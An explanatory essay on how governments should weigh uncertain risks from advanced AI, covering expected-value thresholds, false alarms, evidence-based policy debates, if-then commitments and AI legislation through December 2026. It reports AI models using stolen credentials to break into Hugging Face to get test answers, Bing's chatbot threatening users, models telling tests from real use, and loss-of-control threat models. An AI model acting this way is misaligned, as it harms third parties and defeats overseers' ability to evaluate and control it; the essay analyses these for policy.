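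James also noticed that believing something can help to make it true, as when people win friends by assuming that others like them. Fisher and Severini similarly argue that if artificial general intelligence does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was inevitable and raced to build it first. That is one reason for a government to prepare for transformative AI without announcing that it is coming.

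### What waiting can buy

The simple rule leaves out the value of waiting, because a government that waits may learn whether it needs the precaution. Suppose that in a few years it will know for certain whether the loss is coming, and will pay for the precaution only if it is. If late action removes 5% of the loss, waiting gains 5 − 1 = 4 when the loss is coming and nothing otherwise, or 4p on average. Acting at once gains 30p − 1 on average, which is more than 4p when p is above 1/26. The chance to learn more therefore raises the threshold only slightly, from about 3% to about 4%.

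If late action would still remove 20% of the loss, waiting gains 19p on average and the threshold for acting at once rises to 9%. If late action works as well as early action, waiting is better unless the loss is already certain. The case for waiting is therefore strongest for measures a government could introduce overnight and weakest for those that take years, such as training inspectors or negotiating a treaty. Real news would be less conclusive than the news in this example, which makes waiting less valuable.

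Yudkowsky fears that the final warning will leave little time. Zvi quotes his comparison of the Riemann proof to a private company announcing that it has made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, which the same process might reach. Enriching natural uranium to 15% takes most of the work of enriching it to 90%, so an inspector who waited for weapons-grade material would have little time left. The comparison is weaker in that physicists know how enriched uranium has to be for a bomb, while nobody knows the equivalent for AI.

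Early action also means many false alarms. If governments took precautions against twenty unrelated dangers, each with a 5% chance, they would spend 20 and save 30 on average, but about nineteen of the precautions would look like a waste of money. Zvi's *Rock is Strong*, a reply to an essay by Alexander, describes a security guard at a pillow shop that is robbed once every decade or two. When he hears a noise, it is almost always the wind. If he hears one noise a night and the shop is robbed once in 15 years, the chance that a given noise is a robber is about one in 5,500. If checking costs a dollar's worth of his time and catching a robber would prevent a $10,000 loss, he should check every time.

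A commenter on Astral Codex Ten quotes a complaint that AI safety researchers worried about systems of 10^23 operations, then about systems ten times larger, and were wrong both times. If the danger begins at some unknown size, anyone who warns in time must be wrong about the smaller sizes. But people who warn about an imaginary danger will also be wrong every time, so a few early false alarms don't show much about whether the danger is real. Because people get tired of false alarms, though, there is good reason to keep the first precautions modest.

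### Aliens due in thirty years

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, imagines a superior alien civilisation emailing humanity to warn that it will arrive in thirty to fifty years. Humanity sends an automatic out-of-office reply. Russell thinks that such news ought to cause pandemonium, and that the response to the prospect of superintelligent AI has been much closer to the automatic reply.

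The story is persuasive because nobody would wait to learn what the aliens wanted before preparing, and because thirty years is long enough for preparation to help. But in the story the aliens are certain to arrive, whereas people dispute whether superintelligence will. A closer parallel would be an email with a 10% chance of being genuine and, if it is genuine, a 50% chance that the aliens are hostile. The chance of a loss is then 5%, which is still above the threshold for early action in the first example but well below the threshold for late action.

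In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander uses aliens to illustrate a different mistake, which is going from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". He was responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee the results of a radical new technology, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press, and that extinction is only one distant possibility among many. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long starship approaching Earth, the situation would be completely uncertain, and few people would find that comforting. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want doesn't make the chance of an attack 1%, because the possibilities could be divided up in any number of ways.

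Past cases don't settle the probability either. No major invention has wiped out humanity, but Alexander replies that more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced their predecessors. He then claims that anyone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it 50%. This rule has the same weakness as the list of a hundred possibilities. "The aliens will attack" and "the aliens will trade with us" can't both get 50% if the aliens might also do something else.

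A better version of Cowen's argument is that if nobody can foresee the effects of AI, nobody can foresee the effects of restricting it either, so r is as uncertain as p and might be negative. This uncertainty favours precautions that a government can reverse, but it is not a reason to think AI is safe.

### What survival so far can show

People who wait for events assume that somebody will be there to learn from them, which is true of most disasters. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, recall that the space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before the disaster on its tenth launch in 1986, and that this record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. The record was weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a 5% chance of failing on each flight would complete nine flights 63% of the time. The physicist Richard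 Feynman, who served on the inquiry, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle as low as 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

After the Challenger disaster, NASA stopped flying, redesigned the faulty joint and started again, but after an extinction nobody would be left to correct the mistake or revise their estimate of the risk. Imagine a thousand civilisations that each run a 50% risk of extinction. About 500 would survive, and people in all of them could point to a record with no extinction.

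Philosophers disagree about how much survivors can infer from having survived. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces fifty expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss, even though he would not be alive to wonder about it if they had hit him. On this view, surviving a danger is some evidence that it was smaller than it seemed. But humanity has not yet faced a superintelligence, so its survival so far is weak evidence about what would happen if somebody built one.

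Evidence about the worst outcome therefore has to come from smaller failures. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* describes one from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing two of its models on hacking problems and the models used stolen or compromised credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in search of the answers. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks and co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, said that the three conditions researchers had long named for losing control of AI had now come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it.

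The incident is strong evidence that an AI can use illegal means to pursue a goal its developers didn't intend. It is weaker evidence of catastrophe, because the models were trying to get test answers, people stopped them, and the test itself was about hacking. The UN panel replies that stopping this attack gives no assurance that people could stop a more capable system.

### How much evidence should a policy need?

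The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI's abilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect. If governments act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work or do harm, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people unprotected. More than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, guided the report.

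The report, which recommends no particular policy, stated in February that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control with no clear way for people to regain it. Seven months later, Bengio told the UN Security Council, "We must act now" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). He was speaking for himself. The two statements are consistent, because someone can think a danger is not yet present and still believe there is little time to prevent it.

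In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that governments should adopt "highly committal" policies only if the risks meet a high evidentiary standard. They called for lists of the possible risks and policies, research on how much AI adds to each risk, and a blueprint for which policies to adopt under which conditions.

Casper and colleagues reply that evidence doesn't accumulate by itself. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers advise firms not to write down dangers that an opponent could later use in court. Industries have also asked for more proof to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did in the 1960s. Casper and colleagues add that five of the seventeen authors had industry ties that the article didn't disclose. The complaint is fair,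 but it doesn't make the article's argument wrong.

They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is procedural. They accept that thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen process rules, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count, the United States fully met only one in February 2025, by having an AI safety institute.

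The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since Bommasani and his co-authors also favoured incident reporting and a registry, though they didn't say what regulators should do about them. Casper and his colleagues may underestimate the cost of paperwork, which burdens a small developer more than OpenAI. Process rules also do little by themselves to prevent a disaster. Their main use is to inform later decisions, which helps only if a government can still act on what it learns.

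### Deciding in advance

In a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky proposed "if-then commitments", in which a company or government decides now what it will do if it later observes a particular ability in an AI. For example, if an AI could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure that users could not easily get that help.

People who assign very different probabilities to an event can agree to the same commitment to act if it happens. Suppose keeping the commitment would cost 10 if the event happened. The expected cost is 0.5 for a sceptic who gives the event a 5% chance and 6 for someone who gives it a 60% chance, but the second person also expects the commitment to prevent much more harm.

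Such a commitment works only if its condition can be measured and is met before the danger arrives, and if the people it binds can't quietly drop it. Bengio and colleagues report that models can increasingly tell a test from real use, so a developer might not notice that the condition had been met. Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of advanced AI in 2025, but most such plans are voluntary. Aaronson's signs would have made good conditions in 2006. But no government had promised to act if an AI solved a Millennium Problem, so when one did, people had to start by arguing about what it meant.

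Narayanan and Kapoor distrust any policy that needs an estimate of p, because they think estimates of extinction risk have no sound basis. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they also criticise multiplying such estimates by enormous losses. Some people treat extinction as an almost infinite loss because it would prevent the lives of all future people. The threshold C/(rL) then falls almost to zero, and any precaution seems worthwhile, however unlikely the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. The same reasoning can also justify opposite policies, such as halting AI because it might kill everyone or racing ahead because a rival country's AI might do so.

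They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Suppose better computer security for hospitals and power companies costs 0.5, saves 0.5 by stopping ordinary criminals, and removes 5% of the loss from dangerous AI. It is worth having at any probability. If p is 2%, it gains 0.1, while the early precaution from the first example loses 0.4. If p is 10%, it gains 0.5, while the early precaution gains 2. A reader commented under the essay that governments should also choose policies that help if the risk turns out to be high. Policies that make sense at every estimate are a good place to start, but they may be far too little on their own.

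If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restricting AI development would increase the risk, r is negative and no probability of danger could justify a restriction. So they disagree with people who want a pause at least as much about whether restrictions work as about how likely the danger is.

### What governments had done by December 2026

Several American states had already passed process rules. *United States*, a summary by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, reports that a California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. A New York law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted in February that the European Commission's powers to enforce the EU's AI Act were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

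International agreements were weaker. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #82* reports that the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, but did not agree to slow development. More than 20 countries signed an open letter saying that AI must remain under human control.

In September Trump called warnings about AI safety a "hoax", according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On the 29th he signed an accord on the safety of advanced AI with the heads of six technology companies. He evidently did not wait to be convinced before acting, though the accord required little. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*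 (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." OpenAI and Anthropic had gone further by pledging to slow down, and OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models.

The public was more worried than the accord suggests. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) cites a September poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious proposals in Congress as of 4 December. None had become law, but all three would create a regulator with power to block dangerous models.

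The strongest, the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government limit how fast a company's AI improves, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, AI would go through five doublings in that period, moving from tasks that take a person one week to tasks that take about eight months. The trend may not hold that long, but a law written for the systems of 2026 would probably take effect when systems are much more capable. The exception is the bill's power to order an emergency halt to a system, which the government could use almost immediately. Such a power imposes little burden until it is used, and having it ready lets a government that waits for better evidence still act quickly when the evidence comes.
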